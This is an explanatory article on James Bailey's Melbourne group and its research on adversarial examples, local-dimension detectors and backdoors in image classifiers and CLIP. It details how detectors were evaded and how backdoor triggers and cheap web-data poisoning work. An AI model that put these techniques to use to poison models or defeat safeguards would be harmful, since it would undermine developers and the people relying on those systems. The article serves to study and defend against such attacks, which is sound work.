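# James Bailey's Melbourne group and its research on trustworthy machine learning

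## The people, their careers and what they meant by trustworthy AI

James Bailey is an Australian computer scientist who works on machine learning and data mining. He trained and became a professor at the University of Melbourne, and now heads the Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence at Monash University, also in Melbourne. He and the students and staff who worked with him at the University of Melbourne became known for studying how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail. They proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong. They also worked on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They introduced a way to make "unlearnable" examples, photographs altered so that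 a model trained on them learns little of use. Much of this work came from a wider network of former members and regular co-authors, most of them in China and Singapore.

### Training, testing and where an attacker gets in

An image classifier is a function f with a very large number of adjustable values, called its parameters θ. It takes an image x, stored as a grid of pixel values, and returns a score for each label it can assign. Developers train it on images that people have labelled. For each image, the loss function ℓ(f(x; θ), y) is small when the correct label y gets a high score and large when it does not. The training program repeatedly changes θ in small steps to reduce the average loss. The developers then freeze θ and run the model on a test set of images it has not trained on. Its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly, is good evidence of how it will perform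 on similar images but poor evidence of how it will perform on others.

In an attack at test time the model is finished and θ stays as it is. The attacker takes an image that the model gets right and searches for a perturbation δ, a small change to the pixels, that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps the change too small for people to notice. A common bound for photographs lets each pixel change by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. An attacker who has the model's parameters (a "white-box" attack) can calculate which way to push each pixel. An attacker without them (a "black-box" attack) can query the model many times, or work out δ on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Developers can respond with adversarial training, in which they generate such examples as the model trains and teach it to label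 them correctly.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training examples so that the developer's ordinary training procedure produces a different θ. To plant a backdoor, an attacker might stamp a small pattern on some of the training images and label all of those "cat". The model learns to classify normal images correctly, but also learns to associate the pattern with "cat". Its test accuracy looks normal because no test image carries the pattern. Unlearnable examples also alter the training data, but the person altering it may own the photographs and want to prevent others from training useful models on them, so the changes are meant to lower the model's accuracy.

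### The people

Bailey took his bachelor's degree and his doctorate at Melbourne, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof James Bailey*, a staff profile. He came to attacks on models from data mining. ML Anthology's *Bailey, James*, a page in an index of machine-learning papers, has 64 entries going back to 2008, and many of the older ones deal with clustering: how to sort data into groups, and how to tell whether two groupings agree by more than chance. (One of the 64 is probably not his. A 2019 paper on learning in zero-sum games has a single co-author, Georgios Piliouras, who appears nowhere else in the list, and it looks like the work of a namesake.)

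Bailey took over at Monash in late 2025 or in 2026, since the advertisement for the post, Monash University's *Professor & Head of Department* (2025), went up on 26 August 2025 and closed on 21 September. He remains affiliated with Melbourne as an honorary professorial fellow. According to Monash University's *Leadership team*, he has supervised and taught more than 55 PhD candidates, and only a minority of that work can have been about security. His 2026 papers cover Antarctic sea ice and knee replacements. They also include a detector of adversarial examples for models that combine images and text, and a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules.

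Fifteen papers in the ML Anthology list have titles about adversarial examples, backdoors or unlearnable data, and Xingjun Ma co-wrote fourteen of them. Ma did his PhD at Melbourne, stayed for two years as a postdoctoral fellow, lectured at Deakin University for a year and a half and then joined Fudan University in Shanghai. Ma is listed first and Bailey last on the papers Ma led in 2017 and 2018. In this field, the first author is usually the junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last is the senior researcher who directed it.

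Hanxun Huang did his PhD under Bailey, Ma and Sarah Erfani, according to *Dr Hanxun Huang*, a profile from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. So within a few years Ma had gone from writing papers under senior colleagues at Melbourne to co-supervising a doctorate there. Huang has stayed at Melbourne as a research fellow.

Two other regular collaborators did their PhDs outside Melbourne. Yisen Wang earned his at Tsinghua University in Beijing and came to Melbourne as a visitor hosted by Bailey, according to *Yisen Wang*. He is now on the faculty of Peking University. Yige Li earned his at Xidian University under Xixiang Lyu. According to *Yige Li*, he is now a research fellow under Jun Sun at Singapore Management University and works closely with Ma.

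Over time, the junior researchers moved into senior positions on the author lists. In 2018 Ma led the paper on the detector, with Wang third and Bailey last. In 2020 Ma was last author, just after Bailey, on a paper about why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The 2021 paper on unlearnable examples listed, in order, Huang, Ma, Erfani, Bailey and Wang, the former visitor. Li's two papers on backdoor defences from the same year have Ma as last author and do not include Bailey. In 2025 Huang led a paper on an attack on CLIP, a type of model trained on pairs of images and captions to match pictures with text. Li was the corresponding author, and Bailey was again last.

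The detector and the unlearnable examples are the Melbourne group's work in a fairly strict sense, although both papers also had outside authors. Credit for the backdoor research is more mixed. Bailey co-authored several of those papers, but some of the best-known defences belong to Li, Ma and colleagues elsewhere.

Erfani is the group's other long-term member at Melbourne. Her University of Melbourne publication page, *Sarah Erfani*, lists joint papers with Bailey from 2016 on. One, a technical report from that year, examines how a classifier's vulnerability to perturbation grows with the intrinsic dimensionality of its data, which is close to the idea behind the later detector. She co-wrote the 2021 paper on unlearnable examples and a 2024 paper that used image-generating models to undo that kind of protection. In December 2025, ADM+S (2025) announced that Erfani, then an associate professor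 at Melbourne, had won a Young Tall Poppy Award for research on AI safety assurance.

### The AI Assurance Lab

The University of Melbourne launched its AI Assurance Lab in 2019. AI assurance means testing and certifying that a system is reliable, secure and fit for its use, and the laboratory argues that these checks have not kept up with the spread of AI. Its staff included many people from outside Bailey's group, and he did not head it. On the university's staff list, Christopher Leckie is theme leader for AI assurance, and Bailey and Erfani are among thirteen researchers. Elsewhere the university says about 40 academics are behind the laboratory, including people in software engineering, business processes and human-computer interaction.

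The Australian defence department provided some of the money through its Next Generation Technology Fund, and the laboratory built on earlier work with the department's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group, on adversarial machine learning for cyber security. That background helps explain why the laboratory focused on opponents. Banks, border agencies and network defenders use machine learning to flag abnormal behaviour, and the people they are looking for know this. A fraudster who understands that a model is learning from transaction records can behave in ways that spoil what it learns. The laboratory therefore built tools that attack a client's model before anyone else does, by contaminating its training data, crafting test cases to fool it, or trying to extract private information from it.

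These tools are grouped into testbeds. An explanation testbed explains a model's decisions in a way people can follow. A privacy testbed checks whether an outsider can recover training data from the model. An adversarial testbed generates adversarial examples, and a variation testbed generates unfamiliar inputs that aren't intended as attacks.

As for what all this testing is meant to establish, the University of Melbourne page on the laboratory's aims has four headings:

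- quality, which covers accuracy, robustness, interpretability, usability and bias;
- safety, which here means the response to attack or manipulation;
- privacy;
- reliability, meaning sensitivity to perturbations in the inputs and the environment.

The headings overlap, since robustness under the first is hard to distinguish from reliability under the last, and none sets a threshold that a system must meet. "Safety" also has a narrower meaning here than in most current writing on AI, where it also covers harm a system causes without an attacker.

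### Bailey's argument

Bailey gives a slightly different account in the University of Melbourne's *Would you trust an AI Operative in the field?*, an undated feature article that mixes his direct statements with the writer's summary. He starts with brittleness, saying that AI systems respond well to what they have learned to detect but can become erratic when they encounter something new. The example is a self-driving car trained in a warm place such as California that cannot find its way when there is snow on the road.

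The article makes the next points without attributing them to Bailey, but they are clearly part of the same argument. Engineers cannot find such a weakness by reading the program, because no line of code is faulty. (The behaviour depends on parameters that nobody wrote.) It may also be impossible to train a system in advance for everything it will encounter. Worst of all, the system does not detect when it is making a serious mistake, so it will not stop and ask. Bailey himself makes the final point, that there is no standardised way to verify an AI system, which he considers both an open research problem and an obstacle for industry.

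Bailey proposes breaking assurance into traits and improving them one at a time. *Resilience* is the ability to keep working in unexpected or changing conditions, which the car in the snow lacked. *Explainability* is the ability to give a reason for a decision. The article illustrates it with a photograph of Bailey that a model classified as male, in which light pixels influenced the decision and black ones did not. He thinks explainability matters most where people and machines work as a team, and cites a scouting robot that served with a unit of US Marines. *Competence* is the ability to recognise that an input lies outside what the system can handle. Bailey calls this a very active and very difficult area of research.

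These traits depend on one another more than the list suggests. The article recommends improving resilience by including the relevant scenarios in the training data, but acknowledges that nobody can foresee them all. A system therefore needs competence to handle the scenarios its training leaves out. If competence is as hard to achieve as Bailey says, this approach is weakest in those unforeseen scenarios, which is also where brittle systems are expected to fail.

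The remaining traits concern deliberate attacks. Resistance to adversaries means working correctly even when someone chooses the input to fool the system. Bailey gives physical examples: stickers on a road that made Tesla cars change lanes, a pattern of rust that hid a stop sign from a vision system but not from people, and a T-shirt print that kept software from recognising its wearer. The rust example is related to his own research, as he co-authored *Adversarial Camouflage*, a 2020 paper on making physical attacks look natural. With backdoors, he says, the trigger could be an object in an image or a sound frequency, which might fool the speech recognition at a call centre. He saw no easy way to detect a backdoor, and the article singles out open-source models downloaded from the web as a particular concern. A system with a backdoor can also appear to have the other traits, because it copes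 well with odd conditions and can give sensible explanations on every input anyone thinks to try, until the trigger appears.

Bailey's most contestable claim is that robustness and accuracy trade off. According to the article, one defence against adversarial attack is to make the system very simple, which makes it harder to fool but less accurate than a complex one. Bailey is more careful when quoted directly, saying that it *appears* to be very difficult to get both at once.

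Robustness might reduce accuracy without complexity being the reason. Adversarial training, for example, changes what a model trains on and need not make the model any simpler. *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey Bailey co-wrote, describes adversarial training as widely regarded as the most effective defence against adversarial examples, and the drawback it names is the amount of computation required. So simplicity is at best one route to robustness, and probably not the main one. Whether the robust model still loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs has to be measured, and the article gives no measurements. It is still reasonable to make the more modest claim that a buyer should expect robustness to involve some trade-off, whether in accuracy, computation or something else.

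### From traits to threats

*Safety at Scale* is also the closest thing the network has to a joint statement about large models. Ma, Gao and colleagues published it in September 2025 in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*. It has 48 authors from universities and companies in several countries. Ma is listed first and Bailey second to last, with Huang, Li and Erfani in between. Yisen Wang is not an author. Because so many people wrote it, no single sentence can safely be taken as Bailey's view.

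The survey covers 574 technical papers and divides them first by the kind of model under attack: vision foundation models (general-purpose image models that others adapt), large language models, vision-language pre-training models such as CLIP, vision-language models (which take in pictures and answer in text), diffusion models (which generate images and video), and agents (which use a large model to act through tools). Within each kind, it separates attacks from defences. It lists ten types of attack. Adversarial, backdoor and poisoning attacks are older, while jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, came with language models. Energy-latency attacks make a model waste time and power. Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data, model extraction copies the model, and data extraction pulls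 out what the model has memorised. The tenth type is attacks on agents.

The survey organises the subject by what an opponent can do to a system, whereas Bailey started from the properties a system should have. Explainability and competence have no headings of their own in the survey, and the car in the snow has no obvious place there because nobody was attacking it. The survey's tables list unlearnable examples under backdoor and poisoning attacks, although the Melbourne group presented them as protection for people's personal data. That classification is technically fair, but it shows how much the meaning of "attack" depends on whose side one takes.

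About 60% of the papers are about attacks and 40% about defences, which the survey treats as a gap that researchers should close. These figures measure effort, though, and one good defence could matter more than many attack papers. The survey's advice on attack research is more useful. It argues that a new attack should reveal why a model fails and whether other kinds of model share the weakness, and that breaking the model should not be the goal. It also criticises the field's standard measure, the attack success rate, which counts how often an attack disrupts a model's output but not how much harm follows. It faults most existing benchmarks for being static or testing only one narrow threat, when a deployed system will face conditions that the tests don't include.

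## Detecting adversarial examples by local dimension

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like static. Photographs of cats and trucks fill only a tiny part of it, which researchers often picture as thin, curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) bases the Melbourne group's detector on this picture. It argues that an adversarial example lies just off the surface it started from, and that the spread of its neighbours can be used to detect it. Ma and colleagues presented the work as a talk at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

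When a cat turns its head or the light changes, the image moves along the surface. An attacker can alter every pixel separately, so a perturbation can point in any of the 3,072 directions, most of which lead off the surface. The perturbed image is still very close to the original, but its neighbours probably come from several surfaces, some of them belonging to other classes. If nearly all of them came from the original surface, the model would probably not have changed its answer. Together, these neighbours spread out in more directions than the points of any one surface, so the neighbourhood should look higher-dimensional.

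### Measuring dimension from distances

On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many. In m dimensions the factor is 2 to the power m, so the growth in the number of neighbours reveals m. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this to the surroundings of a single point x. If F(r) is the probability that another data point lies within distance r of x, then

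LID(x) = the limit of r·F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to zero

When F(r) is proportional to r to the power m, this comes out at exactly m. Nobody knows F for real images, so Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours, in order of size:

LID(x) ≈ −1 / [mean of log(r_i / r_k) over i = 1, …, k]

If k = 4 and the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratios to the largest distance are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, their natural logarithms average −0.59, and the estimate is about 1.7. With distances of 3, 3.4, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms average −0.125 and the estimate is about 8.0. The neighbours in the second case are all near the outer edge, as they tend to be in a high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. The estimate depends only on the ratios, so multiplying every distance by ten does not change it.

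Earlier detectors used density, meaning how many data points lie nearby or how close they are. Ma and colleagues gave a small artificial example in which density fails to distinguish a normal point from an adversarial one. Each point had 50 neighbours at the same average distance, 0.19, but the estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

### The detector and its results

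A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, called activations. The detector measures distances between activations instead of between raw pixels. To train it, Ma and colleagues took normal images in batches of 100 and made two copies of each image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size. They included the noisy copies because a classifier should tolerate random noise, so a detector should not flag it. For every image, they computed one LID score per layer, using its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in the normal batch. To separate adversarial images from the rest, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the scores into a probability. In their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the scores distinguished adversarial images well only in the last few layers.

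They reported AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The strongest attack they tried, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The LID detector scored 98.94% against this attack on CIFAR-10, while the best rival, which combined density with a measure of the model's uncertainty, scored 93.77%. An LID detector trained only on the crudest attack, which takes a single step, still scored 93.32% on Carlini and Wagner's. The paper's claim of "large margins" throughout is too generous, because on one multi-step attack the LID detector led the best rival on CIFAR-10 by less than a point, 82.51% to 81.60%.

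Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector. They took 1,000 normal images from each of three datasets and changed the attack to minimise the size of the perturbation, the score of the correct label and the LID together. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on at least 95.7% when it used only one. They concluded that attackers would gain nothing by taking LID into account.

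### How the detector failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, went through nine defences from the same conference and broke seven of them, six completely. The LID detector needed the least cunning. The usual version of Carlini and Wagner's attack stops as soon as the wrong label edges past the right one. An attacker can instead ask for high confidence, so that the search continues until the wrong label leads by a wide margin. Athalye and colleagues generated such examples on the bare classifier, without regard to the detector. Accuracy fell to 2% with a limit of 0.015 on each pixel, about 4 of 255 brightness steps. The detector passed 97% of the altered images as benign, compared with 98% of untouched ones. (A summary table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 5% at twice that limit. A looser limit should only help the attacker,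 so the two figures don't fit together well, but either is ruinous.)

A likely reason is that the detector relies mostly on the last layers, where a high-confidence example is surrounded by ordinary images of the wrong class.

The authors' own attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, an attacker can always succeed, for example by replacing the cat with a real photograph of a dog, so the attack's 100% failure rate was a sign that its search had broken down. Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the nearest neighbours. The search lowers LID by following a gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, which it computes from the points currently nearest to the image. Once the image moves, other points become its nearest neighbours and the direction is wrong. The search ended up with images that either didn't fool the classifier or still set off the detector.

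Athalye and colleagues argued from cases like this that anyone who proposes a defence should test it with an *adaptive* attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence and constrained only by the agreed limits. Ma and colleagues had tried to do this, but their case shows how easily a weak adaptive attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. The attack that succeeded against their detector was not adaptive at all, so the detector failed a much easier test than the one it had seemed to pass.

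Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, asked whether better training could fix the detector. They gave it nearly ideal conditions by training it on the same attack, at the same confidence setting, that it would be tested on. On CIFAR-10 it caught 89% of Carlini and Wagner's examples at the lowest confidence setting, but only 43% at a setting of 20 and 40% at 40. AUC at the highest setting was still 83%, which makes the detector look much better than its 40% detection rate does. Training on a mixture of confidence levels made detection worse, and the rate for the easy, low-confidence examples fell from 89% to 45%.

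They also made adversarial examples on one network and used them against another. On handwritten digits, with an attack called EAD at its highest confidence setting, the detector caught 31% of the examples, and about two thirds both escaped detection and fooled the second network. Detection rates were lower on CIFAR-10, but those figures mean less because most of the transferred examples there did not fool the second network.

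In the slides for their talk, Ma and colleagues answered that they were describing the regions where adversarial examples lie, not proposing a perfect detector. This is consistent with their paper, where they wrote that LID was not meant as a pure defence and left attack confidence to future work. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged this too. But the answer is only partial, because Ma and colleagues had described adversarial regions as having high LID, and examples that a LID detector cannot tell from normal images also count against that description. Athalye and colleagues wondered whether high LID was merely a by-product of certain attacks.

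The slides also included new experiments on networks that used batch normalization, which keeps activations within a standard range during training. On these networks LID did separate high-confidence examples, with an AUC of 98.45% for Carlini and Wagner's attack at a setting of 40, so the failure depended partly on the network. But all eight attacks were standard ones that didn't target the detector, so the experiments don't show whether it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

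### Model size and robustness

Detecting adversarial examples does not make the classifier less fragile. Bailey and his collaborators also studied adversarial training, which changes the classifier, and one of those studies bears directly on his suggestion that a simpler system is harder to fool. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), including Bailey, took a standard image classifier with three stages, each normally containing five blocks of layers. They tried one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage and gave all 125 resulting networks the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They measured robustness as accuracy under a 20-step attack with the usual bound of 8 brightness steps.

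The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It had about half the parameters of the standard model, which ranked 45th. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million. It mattered a great deal where the parameters went, which qualifies the apparent support for Bailey. Removing blocks from the first two stages made the network less robust. Only cuts in the last stage helped, but removing that stage entirely lowered robustness by about two points.

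Huang and colleagues explained this with the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. They proved that an upper bound on this constant grows with width and depth, so a small perturbation can in principle change a bigger network's output more. A network also needs enough capacity to learn the adversarial examples it trains on. Trimming the last stage lowers the Lipschitz constant while keeping capacity in the earlier stages, where it seems to help more.

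They then fixed the best proportions they had found by varying width and scaled the whole network up and down:

| Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Both kinds of accuracy rise with network size, although robustness barely improves above 17 million parameters. Simplifying these networks made them less accurate on ordinary images and easier to fool. Bailey's claim about simplicity therefore does not hold in general, at least for adversarially trained networks of this type. The results support only the narrower claim that some parameters in the last stage do harm and that a designer can remove them.

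The evidence better supports his more cautious remark, that robustness and accuracy appear hard to get together. Athalye and colleagues trained a similar type of network in the ordinary way and reached 95% on CIFAR-10, while the best figure in the table is 88%. The networks differ in their details, so the seven-point gap is only a rough guide, but it is much larger than any gain from the choice of architecture. Under standard adversarial training, the rearranged network scored 50.03% against AutoAttack, a tougher set of attacks, and a conventional network of about the same size scored 49.18%. Adding 500,000 training images, with a method suited to them, brought both networks to about 61%.

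Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) later made a larger study of this kind, *RobArch*. They argued that researchers had rarely held model size constant, which made it unclear where robustness came from. They compared architectural components under fixed parameter budgets and drew 18 design guidelines from the results. Their findings support the view that robustness depends on how a model's components are arranged as well as on its size.

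### A return to geometry

By 2025 the research network had moved on to CLIP, a model whose image encoder many larger systems reuse. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that a single perturbation, added unchanged to any image, can fool many CLIP models. On nine CLIP models not used to create it, the perturbation cut image-classification accuracy by an average of 75.6%, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. It also worked on other datasets and tasks, such as matching images with captions.

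Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for models of this size, so a detector is attractive again. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Bailey and Erfani co-authored, returned to measuring neighbourhoods. A model like CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can compare with the embedding of a caption. Clean embeddings cluster along a few dominant directions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues proved that, if clean embeddings stay close enough to a surface and adversarial ones lie far enough from it, an adversarial embedding will on average be farther from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is. The proof assumes the separation that a detector needs, so the evidence for the method comes mostly from their experiments.

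They compared LID with three other scores, including the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. When attackers ignored the detector, both LID and average distance worked very well on CLIP. With one version of CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, LID had an AUC of 99.31%. Average distance, which the 2018 paper had dismissed, did slightly better at 99.65%. Results were weaker on ALBEF, a model that merges image and text in a shared set of layers. When the attack targeted that merged representation, LID scored 79% on ImageNet and average distance scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

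Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect against an attacker who knows the model and the score in use, and who looks for a perturbation that fools the model while keeping the score low. To avoid the misleading gradients of 2018, they scored the result against a different batch of clean images from the one the attacker had used. On matching images with captions, the AUC for average distance fell from above 96% in most cases to between 50% and 74%. For LID it ranged from 32% to 95%. The lowest figure came from a version of CLIP on which LID had scored 99% before. An AUC of 32% means that the detector usually rated an adversarial image as more normal than a clean one. Their conclusion that GeoDetect "continues to reliably distinguish adversarial from clean samples" is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

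Some of the better LID figures also look suspicious. In one test on ALBEF, the AUC rose from 74% to 90% when the attacker took the detector into account. It should not have risen, because an attacker who knows about the detector can still use the simpler attack. The two tests used different batch sizes, which may explain part of the rise, but the same pattern would appear if the attacker's search had got stuck because the neighbours kept shifting. The separate batch may also protect less than it seems to, because an attacker could optimise against many batches at once. Athalye and colleagues beat randomised defences in a similar way, by averaging over their random choices. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tried an attack that alternates between fooling the model and evading the detector, and reported that GeoDetect remained effective.

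Other recent geometric detectors face the same difficulty. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of the changes that an image would cause in a model's parameters during training, and finds that it is lower for adversarial examples. It reports detecting over 92% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but concentrates on attackers who do not adapt. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tries to replace testing against attacks with proof. It compares a model's embeddings with a rounded-off version of the same space and derives conditions under which a perturbation must leave a detectable mismatch. It also reports robustness to adaptive attackers, but the guarantee holds only locally and under explicit assumptions about the model. Detection is weaker for changes such as blurring, which distort the geometry less.

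## Backdoors, from image classifiers to language models

A detector of adversarial examples has to judge inputs as they arrive. Defenders can look for backdoors earlier, because the attacker must already have left traces in the training data or the finished model.

If the trigger is a small checkerboard on a share p of the training images, all labelled "cat", the average loss that the training program tries to lower has two parts:

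average loss = (1 − p) × (mean loss on clean images) + p × (mean loss on poisoned images)

The program lowers the error on clean and poisoned images without distinguishing between them. The easiest way to lower it on the poisoned images is to learn the checkerboard, since they all contain it and it always comes with the same label. This barely affects the model's performance on clean images, which have no checkerboard. An ordinary accuracy test uses only clean images.

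The drop in accuracy can be tiny. In one experiment in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), a model trained on poisoned pictures of traffic signs labelled 97.38% of clean test images correctly, against 97.87% for a model trained on clean data, and the trigger worked every time. On CIFAR-10 accuracy fell further, from 89.12% to 85.43%, but a developer who has only the poisoned dataset has no better score to compare that with. The attacker had altered a tenth of the training images in both cases, but four of the six attacks tested on CIFAR-10 still worked almost every time when only 0.5% of the images (250 of 50,000) were altered.

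A person looking through the data might notice trucks labelled "cat", or the checkerboards themselves. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids wrong labels by putting the trigger only on images that really do show cats. In *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), Liu, Ma and colleagues, including Bailey, also made the trigger less conspicuous. They overlaid a faint second photograph on images of the target class, so that each looked like a picture taken through a window. Some reflections were sharp, some blurred and some doubled, as happens with thick glass. To find reflections that worked, they repeatedly trained a model and kept the ones that caused the most images to be classified as the target class. Reflections chosen on one dataset also worked on quite different ones. Across five datasets, the attack succeeded at least 75.16% of the time, with changes to less than 3.27% of the training images.

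### Training safely on poisoned data

*Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which Bailey did not co-write, examines whether a developer can train a clean model on a dataset that already contains the attack. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images always fell much faster. For six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data, and stronger attacks generally produced a faster fall. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that the model learns slowly will either fail or need many more poisoned images.

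Picking out the images with the lowest loss is not enough, since many clean images are easy too. After 20 passes with ordinary training, only 26% of the images in the lowest 1% were poisoned, even with the simplest attack. So Li and colleagues changed the rule for those first 20 passes. When the loss ℓ on an image is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual, and when it is below 0.5, training pushes it back up. In symbols, the program minimises

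sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ

The new rule keeps the loss on clean images at around 0.5, but poisoned images are so easy to learn that their loss falls below that. With this rule, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned.

That 1% is 500 images, and about 4,500 other poisoned images remain in the data. Deleting the 500 and retraining from scratch achieves nothing. When Li and colleagues tried it, the trigger still worked every time. Their method keeps the 500 and uses them to undo the backdoor. After 60 passes of ordinary training to restore accuracy, the program spends the last 20 minimising

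(mean loss on all other images) − (mean loss on the 500 isolated images)

The minus sign makes the model worse at giving the isolated images the attacker's label. Since all the poisoned images share a target label and usually a trigger, breaking the link between trigger and label on 500 of them largely breaks it on the rest, even though the rest stay in the data and training on them reinforces the link.

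Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, compared with 20.40% for the best rival method. Accuracy on clean images was 84.76%, slightly higher than with no defence. But an attack that builds its trigger by mixing ordinary image features still succeeded 29.81% of the time, and one that blends a pattern into the whole picture succeeded between 16% and 25% of the time, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues suspect that the model treats blended triggers like the natural blemishes found in clean images. Window reflections might well cause the same problem, but the reflection attack was not among the ten tested.

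The method assumes that the attacker can alter the data but does not control the training, and that the backdoor leads to one particular label. The developer does not need to know the trigger or how many images contain it. When half the images were poisoned, none of four attacks succeeded more than 27% of the time. At 70%, two of the four succeeded more than half the time, though Li and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody should train on such data. An attacker who designs a trigger that the model learns slowly is more worrying. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might keep the loss above the threshold, but they did not know how to build one without controlling the training. They left the question for later, which is a serious gap given what happened to the LID detector.

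### Screening captioned images from the web

Looking for low loss did not work well on CLIP. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* and mostly got AUCs between 47% and 64%, close to guessing. On the most basic attack the AUC was 28%, meaning that poisoned images usually had a higher loss than clean ones. CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch to its own caption and not to the others. The loss on an image therefore depends on which other pairs are in the batch, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this noise hides the difference between poisoned and clean images. Li and Ma are co-authors, with Bailey last, so the clearest evidence against the method outside its original setting comes from the same network that developed it.

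CLIP also needs a defence more urgently than an ordinary classifier. Its training data usually comes from the web, and earlier work had shown that an attacker needs to poison only 0.01% of it to plant a backdoor. Web datasets are often lists of links, so anyone who buys an expired domain can change the images that its links lead to. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a large dataset this way costs about $10, and poisoning 0.1% about $10,000.

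They worked mainly with CC3M, a public collection of captioned images. They could still download 2.3 million image-caption pairs, so a rate of 0.01% is about 230 pairs. In the basic attack, the images in those pairs had a small black-and-white patch and captions such as "a photo of a banana". After training, the model classified any photograph with the patch as a banana.

To find the poisoned pairs, Huang and colleagues first train CLIP on the suspect data and then look at where it places each image. The poisoned images share a trigger and similar captions, so the model places them close together and far from everything else. The detector compares each image with only a small random batch, and at such a low poisoning rate the batch will probably contain no other poisoned image (the chance is about 90% for a batch of 1,024). The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then distant clean images,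 which makes it an outlier.

The simplest score is d(q), the distance from an image q to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k set to 16. A second score, SLOF, compares that distance with the same distance for each neighbour o:

SLOF(q) = mean of d(q) / d(o) over the k neighbours

DAO, a third, raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's LID, the measure of local dimension from the group's 2018 detector:

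DAO(q) = mean of [d(q) / d(o)]^LID(o) over the k neighbours

If q is twice as far from its 16th neighbour as its neighbours are from theirs, SLOF is 2. If the neighbours also have an LID of 5, DAO is 32. DAO uses LID as an exponent because, in a high-dimensional space, a modest increase in distance means a large drop in density.

With a standard image encoder, ResNet-50, SLOF and DAO had AUCs above 97% on all ten attacks, and plain distance did nearly as well. LID on its own, the measure that made the group known, was often less useful than plain distance, as it had been with adversarial examples on CLIP. It scored 99% on the patch at the lowest poisoning rate, but fell to 70% when the rate rose to 0.1% and to almost zero at 1%, where it ranked nearly every poisoned image as more normal than the clean ones. Results were weaker with the vision transformer, a newer type of encoder, where SLOF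 ranged from 71% to 99%. The lowest figure is for a clean-label attack that worked only 19% of the time on that encoder. Huang and colleagues recommend screening with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the remaining data.

Screening CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, or one processor-hour. This doesn't include the time needed to train CLIP twice, first on the suspect data, which takes roughly 100 processor-hours, and again after screening.

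Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained, which removed most of the backdoors. Success rates fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, but were still 9.6% for one that uses a photo filter as its trigger and 15% for one with several triggers and targets. For the basic patch attack, discarding 1% was enough. Accuracy barely changed, partly because some of the discarded data was useless, such as placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available" paired with captions for the missing photographs.

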